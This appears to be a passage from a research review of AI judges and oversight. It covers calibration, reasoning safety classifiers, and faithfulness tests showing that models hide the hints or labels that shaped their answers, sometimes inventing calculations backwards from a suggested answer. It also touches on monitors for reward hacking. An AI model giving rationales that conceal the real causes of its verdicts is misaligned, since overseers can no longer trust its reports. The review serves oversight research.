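Reasoning doesn't reliably solve this problem for judges that watch for reward hacking during training either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that reasoning made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate. It also found that a judge's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would hold up.

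A better test of a judge would therefore use answers from a model that has been trained to score well with that judge. People would have to check at least some of those answers, since a second AI judge may make the same mistakes as the first.

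## How writing out reasons changes a judge's confidence

An AI judge that scores an answer 7 out of 9 may have been almost certain of the 7, or nearly as likely to write 8. Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. When the next token is a score, these probabilities form a distribution over the possible scores. The *mode* is the most probable score, which is the one a judge normally writes. The *mean* is the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

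mean = Σ k · p(k)

where k is a score and p(k) is its probability. Suppose a judge scores two answers separately:

| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7 | 7.3 |
| Second answer | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7 | 6.7 |

The judge would write 7 for both, but the means favour the first answer.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four AI judges on two collections of paired answers. Taking the mean of a judge's distribution over possible judgments was more accurate than taking the mode, its most likely judgment, in 92 of 120 comparisons, largely because the mode produced so many ties. When Llama 3.1 8B scored RewardBench answers without explaining, both answers had the same mode in 35% of the pairs. The better answer still had the higher mean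 in 69% of those pairs.

The mean's advantage over the mode shrank when judges wrote a short explanation before each score, because explaining narrowed the distribution of scores. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged 0.82 points without an explanation and 0.31 with one. For Llama, the figures were 0.81 and 0.48. When a distribution is very narrow, the mean is almost the same as the mode, so it adds little information. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when judges scored one answer at a time, without and with an explanation.

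| Judge | Using the mode | Using the mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% → 85.1% | 88.0% → 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% → 69.6% | 79.3% → 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% → 60.4% | 72.1% → 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% → 64.3% | 75.2% → 64.6% |

The researchers also had judges score both answers in one prompt. Across both ways of scoring, judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the mean.

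Explaining usually helped, however, when the judge had to name the better answer instead of scoring each one. On the other collection, MT-Bench, Prometheus 2 was right 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without. The exception was on RewardBench, where GPT-4o scored 88.6% with an explanation and 90.5% without. Wang, Zhang and Choi think comparing two answers directly is hard for a small model, so reasoning helps it more than losing information from the distribution hurts it. Scoring each answer first already breaks the comparison into steps.

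The reasoning judges in the previous section also chose between two answers, so their gains don't conflict with these losses. Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one prompt per task and asked for a brief explanation, so a long chain of thought might have a different effect.

### Committing to one line of argument

The proposed cause of the narrowing is that a judge commits to one line of argument as it writes. Before it starts, it could explain its score in many ways, and some would lead to a higher score than others. Its overall probability for a score combines all of them:

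p(score) = Σ p(explanation) · p(score given that explanation)

A judge that writes one explanation and then a score uses only one term of this sum. Suppose an essay is well organised but relies on a doubtful statistic. In six runs out of ten, the judge starts with the organisation and becomes almost certain of an 8. In the other four, it starts with the statistic and becomes almost certain of a 4. The mean score across all runs is 6.4 and the standard deviation is about 2 points, but someone who saw only one run would see no sign of doubt.

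Averaging the scores from many explanations could restore the lost uncertainty, although Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this. It would work only if different runs reached different conclusions. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often runs differ when models answer exam questions. Two sizes of Qwen3 answered 1,171 questions eight times each, with thinking on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when thinking was on. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the chance of a match rose from 60% to 75% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

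Thinking also reduced the number of errors, so the remaining ones might have come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by looking only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough of these questions, and in all nine, matching errors were still more common with thinking. If judging works the same way, running a reasoning judge several times will reveal less doubt than one might hope. It would still reveal some, since agreement among the eight answers was a good sign of correctness in both modes.

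The probability of the final answer was a less dependable sign. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six signals. In the smaller model's results, a high probability counted toward the answer being right when thinking was off, but toward it being wrong when thinking was on. Althoubi's explanation is that once a chain of thought has settled on an answer, the final probability reflects how firmly it settled. The larger model did not show this reversal, and the smaller model's result might change if the formula left out the other five signals.

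### Catching unsafe outputs with few false alarms

A judge's confidence matters most when an organisation can tolerate very few false alarms. A filter that blocks one harmless request in ten would drive users away, so its operator might require a false-positive rate of at most 1%. To meet that limit, the operator can raise the cut-off on the filter's probability of "unsafe" until no more than 1% of safe requests exceed it.

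In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how reasoning affects recall, the share of unsafe items caught, when a model may flag at most 1% of safe items. They trained Llama 3 8B to classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe, then ran it on nine test sets with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but at the usual 50% cut-off for flagging an item, the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe items. When the researchers raised the cut-off to meet the 1% limit, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe items, compared with 40.0% without reasoning.

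The table adds the d′ that these average recall figures imply, using the formula for discrimination from the first section.

| False-positive rate | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning | d′ without reasoning | d′ with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% | 2.07 | 1.24 |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% | 1.97 | 1.54 |

If the scores of safe and unsafe items followed two bell curves of equal width, d′ would be the same at every cut-off. It is roughly constant without reasoning, but with reasoning it falls as the cut-off gets stricter, from 1.76 at the ordinary cut-off to 1.24 at the 1% limit. Reasoning therefore moved the threshold and also gave some safe items scores as high as those of the most clearly unsafe ones, so a strict cut-off can't separate them.

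Suppose a company checks 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier would raise about 990 false alarms among the 99,000 safe outputs, with or without reasoning. It would catch 138 unsafe outputs with reasoning and 400 without. A person who reviewed everything it flagged would find about one unsafe output in every eight with reasoning, and about one in every three and a half without. At the ordinary cut-off, the classifier with reasoning would catch 769 unsafe outputs but raise about 15,100 false alarms.

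These recall figures are averages, and the gap varied widely between test sets. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to chatbots, recall at the 1% limit was 27.3% with reasoning and 63.0% without. On XSTest, which includes harmless replies that look dangerous, recall was 0% with reasoning and 78.2% without.

Safety training caused much of the gap. Before it, the same Llama model caught 29.5% of unsafe items with reasoning and 31.8% without, at the 1% limit. The training examples included written reasoning, but after training, the model did worse when it reasoned and better when it didn't. Reasoning also lowered recall in models without this training. QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, caught 8.1% of unsafe items when it reasoned and 31.7% with its reasoning turned off.

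Checking answers against a source document gave more mixed results. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, again with false alarms limited to 1%. With reasoning, the false alarm rate on this set was only 2.4% at the ordinary cut-off, so the operator would hardly need to raise the cut-off to meet the limit. Across all six sets of this kind, however, QwQ-32B caught fewer unsupported answers with reasoning (39.2%) than without (51.8%).

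### Reading confidence after every token

To find out where the confident errors came from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the chain of thought after each token, added the beginning of a verdict, and read the probability that the model would complete it with "unsafe". In one example, from a Llama model without safety training, this probability rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning, though the message was harmless. The average across all false alarms also rose steadily in every setting they examined.

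This average exaggerates the problem because it includes only safe items that the model ended up calling unsafe. Their final probabilities had to be high, so many of them must have risen during reasoning. The researchers' count of changed verdicts also includes the items that reasoning corrected. Without reasoning, a Llama 8B model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and caused 63 new false alarms, but it made the model very confident about some of the errors that remained.

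In the safety-trained model, most scores after reasoning were below 10% or above 90%, while many scores without reasoning fell between 30% and 70%. An operator can use extreme scores by setting the cut-off at 99.9% instead of 70%, as long as unsafe items score higher than safe ones. They often don't when the model is as confident in its errors as in its correct verdicts.

The operator could also tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, which raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% limit. Even with such instructions, models generally did better without reasoning.

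### A safety classifier trained without the reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two copies of the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 conversations. One learned to write its reasoning before the label, and the other learned to write only the label. This design tests the effect of learning to write reasons, which can't be measured by comparing two modes of one trained model. The F1 scores were nearly the same, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, but Na points out that the test sets may be too easy for reasoning to help.

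Na also built LeanGuard, a smaller model that reads the whole text and produces a label in one step. It scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. These figures resemble Chegini's but are weaker evidence about reasoning, because LeanGuard and the reasoning classifier also differ in architecture.

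One of Na's measurements seems to contradict the steady rise in confidence that Chegini and colleagues found. Na trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the reasoning model's internal activity at the end of its chain of thought, then applied it to earlier points. Measured this way, confidence was about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the end. When the model wrote new reasoning for the same input, its verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. Both results could be right, since confidence can rise for false alarms and fall for other items while the average stays flat. The two studies also used different models and different measures of confidence.

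Extreme scores cause a problem even for an organisation with no strict limit on false alarms. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na found that a reasoning classifier for text and images gave 99.8% of items a score of practically zero or one. An operator who wanted people to review doubtful cases would have almost no way to identify them. A classifier without reasoning gave more varied scores. When it referred the half of its cases it was least sure about for review, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The reasoning classifier was still better at spotting harmful requests, mainly because it did better on images.

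### When the starting belief predicts the change

A judge that keeps finding support for its first impression will become more confident whether or not that impression is right. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a way to detect this without an answer key. It relies on a rule about rational belief. Suppose a reviewer thinks a research paper has a 70% chance of acceptance but expects to say 80% after thinking it over. The reviewer should say 80% now, because nothing new has to happen to justify the increase. Real evidence can move a belief in either direction, but the changes that a rational person expects must average out to zero:

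E[Δb | b₀ = p] = 0 for every p

where b₀ is the starting belief, expressed as a probability, and Δb is the change in that belief. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. To test whether a model follows the rule, the researchers collected its starting beliefs and changes of belief on many questions and fitted a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + M · b₀ + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It is zero if the starting belief doesn't predict the change. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones. If M is 0.1, two papers that start with a 30% and a 70% chance of acceptance will on average be 44 points apart, instead of 40, after one step of reasoning. The gap can keep growing with each step.

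He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept research papers at a conference. The score was positive in 51 of 54 tests with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for research papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. The decisions about papers are the closest to oversight, since the model judged each paper from its abstract and the reviewers' arguments. Telling models to think critically barely helped, lowering the average score across all tests from 0.075 to 0.072.

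Models with higher Martingale Scores tended to make worse forecasts, as measured by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. Models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with a score around 0.04 did worse. There was no such relationship for judgments of research papers, perhaps because conference decisions are an unreliable measure of quality.

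The main weakness is the way belief was measured. GPT-4o read each passage of reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported a conclusion. Random errors in estimating the starting belief would push the Martingale Score down, because an estimate that was too high by chance would usually be followed by a lower one. But early passages may sound more tentative than later ones even if the model's view hasn't changed, which would push the score up. Two people who repeated some of the readings largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they could also have mistaken tentative wording for weaker belief.

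### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

In other experiments, reasoning made models' stated confidence more accurate. Researchers often measure this with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its stated confidence is 95% on 60 of them, and 48 of those answers are right (80%). Its stated confidence is 65% on the other 40, and 26 of those are right (65%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

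*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models not trained to reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because on one set of factual questions GLM-Z1 was right less often than its counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246).

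The paper also compares Qwen3 with thinking off and on, reporting calibration errors of 0.207 and 0.063 respectively on trivia questions. However, its figures for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to those for a different model, QwQ, on every dataset, which is probably a copying error. Another experiment is a better test of a single model. When the researchers showed GLM-4, an ordinary model, three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning, its calibration error on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

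The kind of reasoning made a large difference. Yoon and colleagues took chains of thought from a reasoning model and removed the parts where it explored alternatives or changed course, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. The model's calibration error on trivia rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than the 0.150 it had with no reasoning. This fits the idea that committing to one line of argument causes overconfidence. It may also explain why brief explanations narrowed the distributions so much in Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiment, since a few sentences leave a judge little room to consider counterarguments.

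More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning after they had finished. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested models on statements about climate science that experts had labelled by confidence level. Reasoning models did best overall, but letting them reason for longer made them overconfident.

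Part of the conflict with the safety experiments arises because the studies measured confidence differently. Yoon and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, while Chegini and colleagues mostly used the probability of the verdict token. When Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence, reasoning raised its average recall (the share of unsafe items caught) at the 1% limit from 10.0% to 15.5%. With token probabilities, reasoning lowered recall from 30.6% to 16.8%. Even with reasoning, recall was still lower with stated confidence than with token probabilities, probably because models choose from a few round numbers, which leaves the operator little room to adjust the cut-off.

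A judge can also be perfectly calibrated and still catch few unsafe outputs under a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose it checks 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe outputs. It rates 1,000 of them 95% likely to be unsafe, and 950 of those are. It rates the rest 5% likely to be unsafe, and 50 of those are. Its calibration error is zero and its accuracy is 95%. But if at most 1% of safe outputs may be flagged, only 10 false alarms are allowed, and the high-scoring group contains 50 safe outputs with the same score as the unsafe ones. The operator could flag nothing, or flag a random fifth of that group, which would catch about 190 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs.

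## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict

A judge can reach the right verdict with the right degree of confidence and still give reasons that played no part in it. Whether an explanation reports the verdict's cause is therefore a separate question from whether explaining changes the verdict. The women who wrote about posters before choosing one probably did choose partly for the reasons they had written, so those reasons were fairly faithful, even though they led to choices the women liked less. But when a reviewer rejects an answer on instinct and then thinks of a respectable objection, the verdict may be sound, while the objection will mislead a manager about how the reviewer decides.

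### Reasons for choosing identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who later ran the poster experiment, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

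In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave a related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide", which was probably as true of students who hadn't seen the words.

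Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within about 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Everyone who had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help, credited the twirling instead.

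Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer what influenced them from general beliefs about cause and effect. Their reports will therefore be right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A reviewer who rejects a proof because of an arithmetic error will probably say so, but one who prefers an answer because it came first on the screen probably won't mention the order.

These studies don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected errors. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's related studies found that participants did have some access to their own. The stockings study also can't show that any particular shopper gave a false reason, because although position influenced the group's choices,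 that shopper may have chosen the pair on the right because it felt softest.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual's stated reasons were not the ones that produced the choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times with each participant, he used a card trick to hand over the other woman's photograph instead.

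Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. The total rose to no more than 26% after the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the switched photographs. Participants who missed a switch explained why they had preferred a woman they had just rejected. Some cited features that only she had, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found the reasons for switched choices as certain, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real ones. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a switch *choice blindness*, and psychologists call the sincere invention of reasons *confabulation*.

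Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to mention it. People who had noticed nothing often reacted with surprise when they learned of the trick, and 84% of them had just said they would notice such a switch. The researchers accept that a more searching test would have revealed more detections, and that most people would have spotted the switches if warned to look for them.

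Similar results with jams and teas help answer another objection, that nobody cares much which of two strangers is prettier. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people taste jams or smell teas, then sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the researchers swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect remains when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

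The experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made, but not that their reasons for real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility only as a "radical reading" of the results. The risk for oversight is probably greatest when a reviewer has to explain an old decision from the file. Like the participants who were handed the wrong photograph, the reviewer will see a recorded verdict and look for something in the output that supports it. If a clerk had recorded the wrong verdict, the reviewer might well defend it.

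### Planting a hint

Researchers can run a cleaner test on a language model because they can ask it the same question twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a faithful explanation must include every important cause of the decision. To test whether a model's explanation does, researchers record its answer to a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

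Barez and colleagues describe the best-known results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. On later questions, the models often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. They never mentioned the pattern and wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

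In one case, researchers traced the model's internal activity as it answered a question that required trigonometry. The prompt suggested that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Anyone who read the calculation would have thought the model worked out the cosine first, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards to find a cosine value that would produce it.

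Models can also misdescribe how they reached a right answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup, such as adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying. Nisbett and Wilson would expect the same from a person, since the school method is the most plausible explanation of how anyone adds two numbers.

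### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test shows that an explanation is incomplete, not that it is false, because no short text could list everything that influenced a model's answer. They ran the test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the written reasoning had been affecting the answers even though it left out the hint.

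They also generated many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that Gemma 3 4B would mention it in at least one of 16 attempts was close to 90%. That sounds reassuring, but an auditor usually has only one rationale to read. If the model mentioned the professor in 13% of its attempts at every question, it would do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time:

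1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting, extra attempts made little difference for any of them.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it leaves out a hint. But for an auditor, an omission can be as serious as a falsehood. If a judge marks an essay down because of the author's name and then lists three real grammatical mistakes, every statement in the rationale is true, but the auditor won't learn that the name affected the mark.

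### Preferences that arrive through a tool

Many AI systems now gather information while they work, for example by searching files or reading email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether it matters how a hint reaches the model. They gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics or outlook. This evidence came either in the user's message or from a tool, and was either a plain summary or raw material such as the user's emails. To pass, a model had to state in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor its answer to the user's views, not just mention them.

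When their answers matched the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to say they had followed it if the evidence of that preference came from a tool rather than the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model was also less likely to say so when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven of them, but for four of those seven, this was mostly because they became less likely to acknowledge following preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed little.

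Some of these matches may be coincidences. Each question had two sides, so a model that ignored the evidence could still take the user's side by chance, and it would then have no decision to report. If models attend less to tools than to messages, a larger share of the tool matches would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers. Its score is how often it rated a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read the chain of thought, and at most 0.02 lower when it could read only the conversation and the answer, so the chain of thought added very little.

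### Labels that judges don't mention

In the same way, AI judges leave out things that influenced their verdicts. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose between two answers and give a short reason. They gave the answers false labels, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", and then swapped the labels. The table shows how many percentage points the "new" label added to an answer's chance of winning, and how often the judge mentioned the date. It omits Claude 3 Haiku, which never mentioned the date, though the label shifted its verdicts on stories by 71 points.

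| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: date mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Gemma and Qwen often cited the date when they judged factual answers but almost never when they judged stories, although the date influenced both kinds of judgment about equally. A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, so its age is a respectable reason to reject it, but age is a strange reason to reject a story. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, these judges seem to have reported an influence mainly when it sounded like a good reason. The judges also favoured answers labelled as the work of an expert or a human over those labelled as the work of an AI, and mentioned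 the label in at most 2% of cases. All six models are now old, and each test used only 100 pairs of answers.

### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong verdicts come with muddled rationales, using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People had compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained every choice. Twelve AI judges then made the same comparisons, writing a rationale before each verdict. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the human one.

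In an automatic test, 65.8% of the rationales for wrong verdicts supported the judge's own choice. The real figure is probably higher, because people who read a sample of the rationales without seeing the answers could identify the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of them. Only 2% pointed to the right verdict, and most of the remaining 11% were unclear.

This consistency is unsurprising, because a judge that writes its reasons first will usually choose the verdict they support. Agreement between a rationale and its verdict is therefore very weak evidence that the verdict is right, although a contradiction is a sign that something went wrong. Rationales for wrong verdicts did cover somewhat less of the human annotators' reasoning, scoring 21 to 23 out of 100, compared with 36 to 39 for right verdicts. But an overseer would need a person's reasons to make that comparison, and would then probably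 have the person's verdict too.

A judge that gives its verdict first seldom reverses it in the text that follows. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told small open models to name the better of two answers with a single character, then let them keep writing. For each model, they examined 300 pairs in which it had opened with a choice. Llama 3.1 8B never reversed its initial choice. Qwen3 8B did so in 2.8% of the cases with a readable final verdict, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4% and Qwen3 4B in 5.5%. In a typical reversal, the model first chose X, then concluded that Y followed the instructions better.

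The low rate of reversal could mean that the models were justifying a hasty choice, or that they had chosen well enough to have no reason to change. In another part of the study, Villuri and colleagues looked at pairs on which the Qwen3 models would have begun with something other than a verdict. They checked which answer the model would have picked if forced to choose at once, with the answers shown in both orders. In 90% of 924 cases, it would have picked the same position both times, almost always the first, regardless of which answer was there. A model that then had to justify that choice would be in the same situation as the shoppers who explained why the stockings on the right were better.

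Letting the models write before choosing reduced this figure to 48%, about what coin tosses would produce. Their accuracy on these pairs was close to chance whether or not they wrote first. Writing removed their tendency to choose the first answer but gave them no real basis for a verdict.

### Tasks that can't be done without the reasoning

Some researchers reply that hint tests are unfairly easy, because a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning. If it can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps should reveal more about how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them.

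*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. The researchers took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. On school mathematics problems, which were easy for the model, the error led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, so the answer usually didn't depend on the written steps being correct. That rose to 22.3% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. When the researchers changed only numbers, the error carried through in 64.5% of multistep arithmetic problems from the hardest set.

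The pattern supports the reply, but a question can be difficult without requiring reasoning. Among the MMLU subjects, planted errors changed 53.7% of answers about global facts and only 7.5% of those about high-school psychology. A model can't work out a country's birth rate by reasoning, so the planted errors probably changed its answers on such questions because it hadn't learned the correct facts. Even when the written steps determine the answer, an unstated influence may have determined those steps. For example, a judge that sees an answer labeled "expert" may look harder for its strengths, then choose it because of them.

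A rationale is therefore most informative when the judge had to calculate or look something up, as in the problem about how many times seven divides a product, and least informative when the judge could have decided at a glance. Judges may be able to assign many safety labels at a glance, since Na's LeanGuard classifier matched reasoning models without writing anything.

### What a rationale is worth to an auditor

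Suppose a judge rejects a legal memo and explains that the memo cites a case that doesn't exist. Anyone with a legal database can check whether the case exists. If it doesn't, the rejection was justified, whatever caused it. But this check can't show whether the missing case caused the rejection. The judge may have rejected the memo because a label said an AI wrote it. If so, the judge may also reject a sound memo with the same label and cite some other fault.

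A checkable rationale is more useful for a rejection than for an approval. One confirmed fault can be enough to reject a memo, but an auditor who confirms every merit the judge listed still doesn't know whether the judge missed a fault.

Checking a rationale is also harder than it sounds. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three AI judges then checked either the replaced step, shown with the steps before it, or the whole solution. The d′ values come from applying the formula in the first section to the percentages.

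| Judge | Single steps flagged: faulty / sound | d′ | Whole solutions flagged: faulty / sound | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% / 11% | 2.15 | 89% / 55% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% / 30% | 2.15 | 88% / 49% | 1.21 |
| o4-mini | 92% / 10% | 2.66 | 94% / 40% | 1.81 |

DeepSeek caught the most faulty steps, but only because it flagged steps more readily than GPT-4.1, which was equally good at telling faulty steps from sound ones. All three judges did much worse with whole solutions. They flagged 40% to 55% of the flawless ones and identified the exact faulty step in only 56% to 68% of the others. An auditor who uses an AI to check rationales should therefore have it check one claim at a time.

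The judges were worst at noticing omissions. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from solutions, the judges still rated their completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. Rationales also usually omit the influences that matter most to an auditor, such as a label or the order of the answers, so even a careful reading is unlikely to reveal them.

Auditors can look for those influences in the verdicts instead. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes changing something that shouldn't matter, such as a label, while keeping the texts the same. A reliable judge should give the same verdict and much the same explanation. A human reviewer would remember the first version, so an organisation would have to show the two versions to different reviewers or compare many past decisions. For example, the HelpSteer2-Preference raters seldom mentioned style, but an auditor could test whether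 it influenced them by checking how often they chose the friendlier of two equally accurate answers.

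## Requiring human reviewers to justify their decisions

Knowing that someone will ask for their reasons can change what reviewers decide, even if the reasons they give are a poor record of how they decided. Psychologists call this expectation of having to justify oneself to others *accountability*. It can affect reviewers before they write anything, and unlike explaining something privately, it gives them a particular reader to satisfy.

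Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability helps only under certain conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn before forming a judgment that they will have to justify it, if they don't know the views of the audience they will answer to, and if that audience cares about how they reach the judgment. People who know the audience's views tend to adopt them, and people who have already taken a position tend to defend it. Tetlock later told *Government Executive* (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and added the condition that people must respect the audience.

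Many review processes don't meet these conditions. For example, a content reviewer may know that the manager who reads the reviewer's explanations dislikes blocking paying customers, or may not have to write any until a customer complains.

### The same announcement with opposite effects

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the first two conditions with 325 people. Participants wrote down their thoughts about four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition, and rated their opinions. Some believed all their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative, or left unstated. Half of each group wrote their thoughts before rating their opinions and half afterwards, but everyone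 who expected to justify their opinions knew this before rating them.

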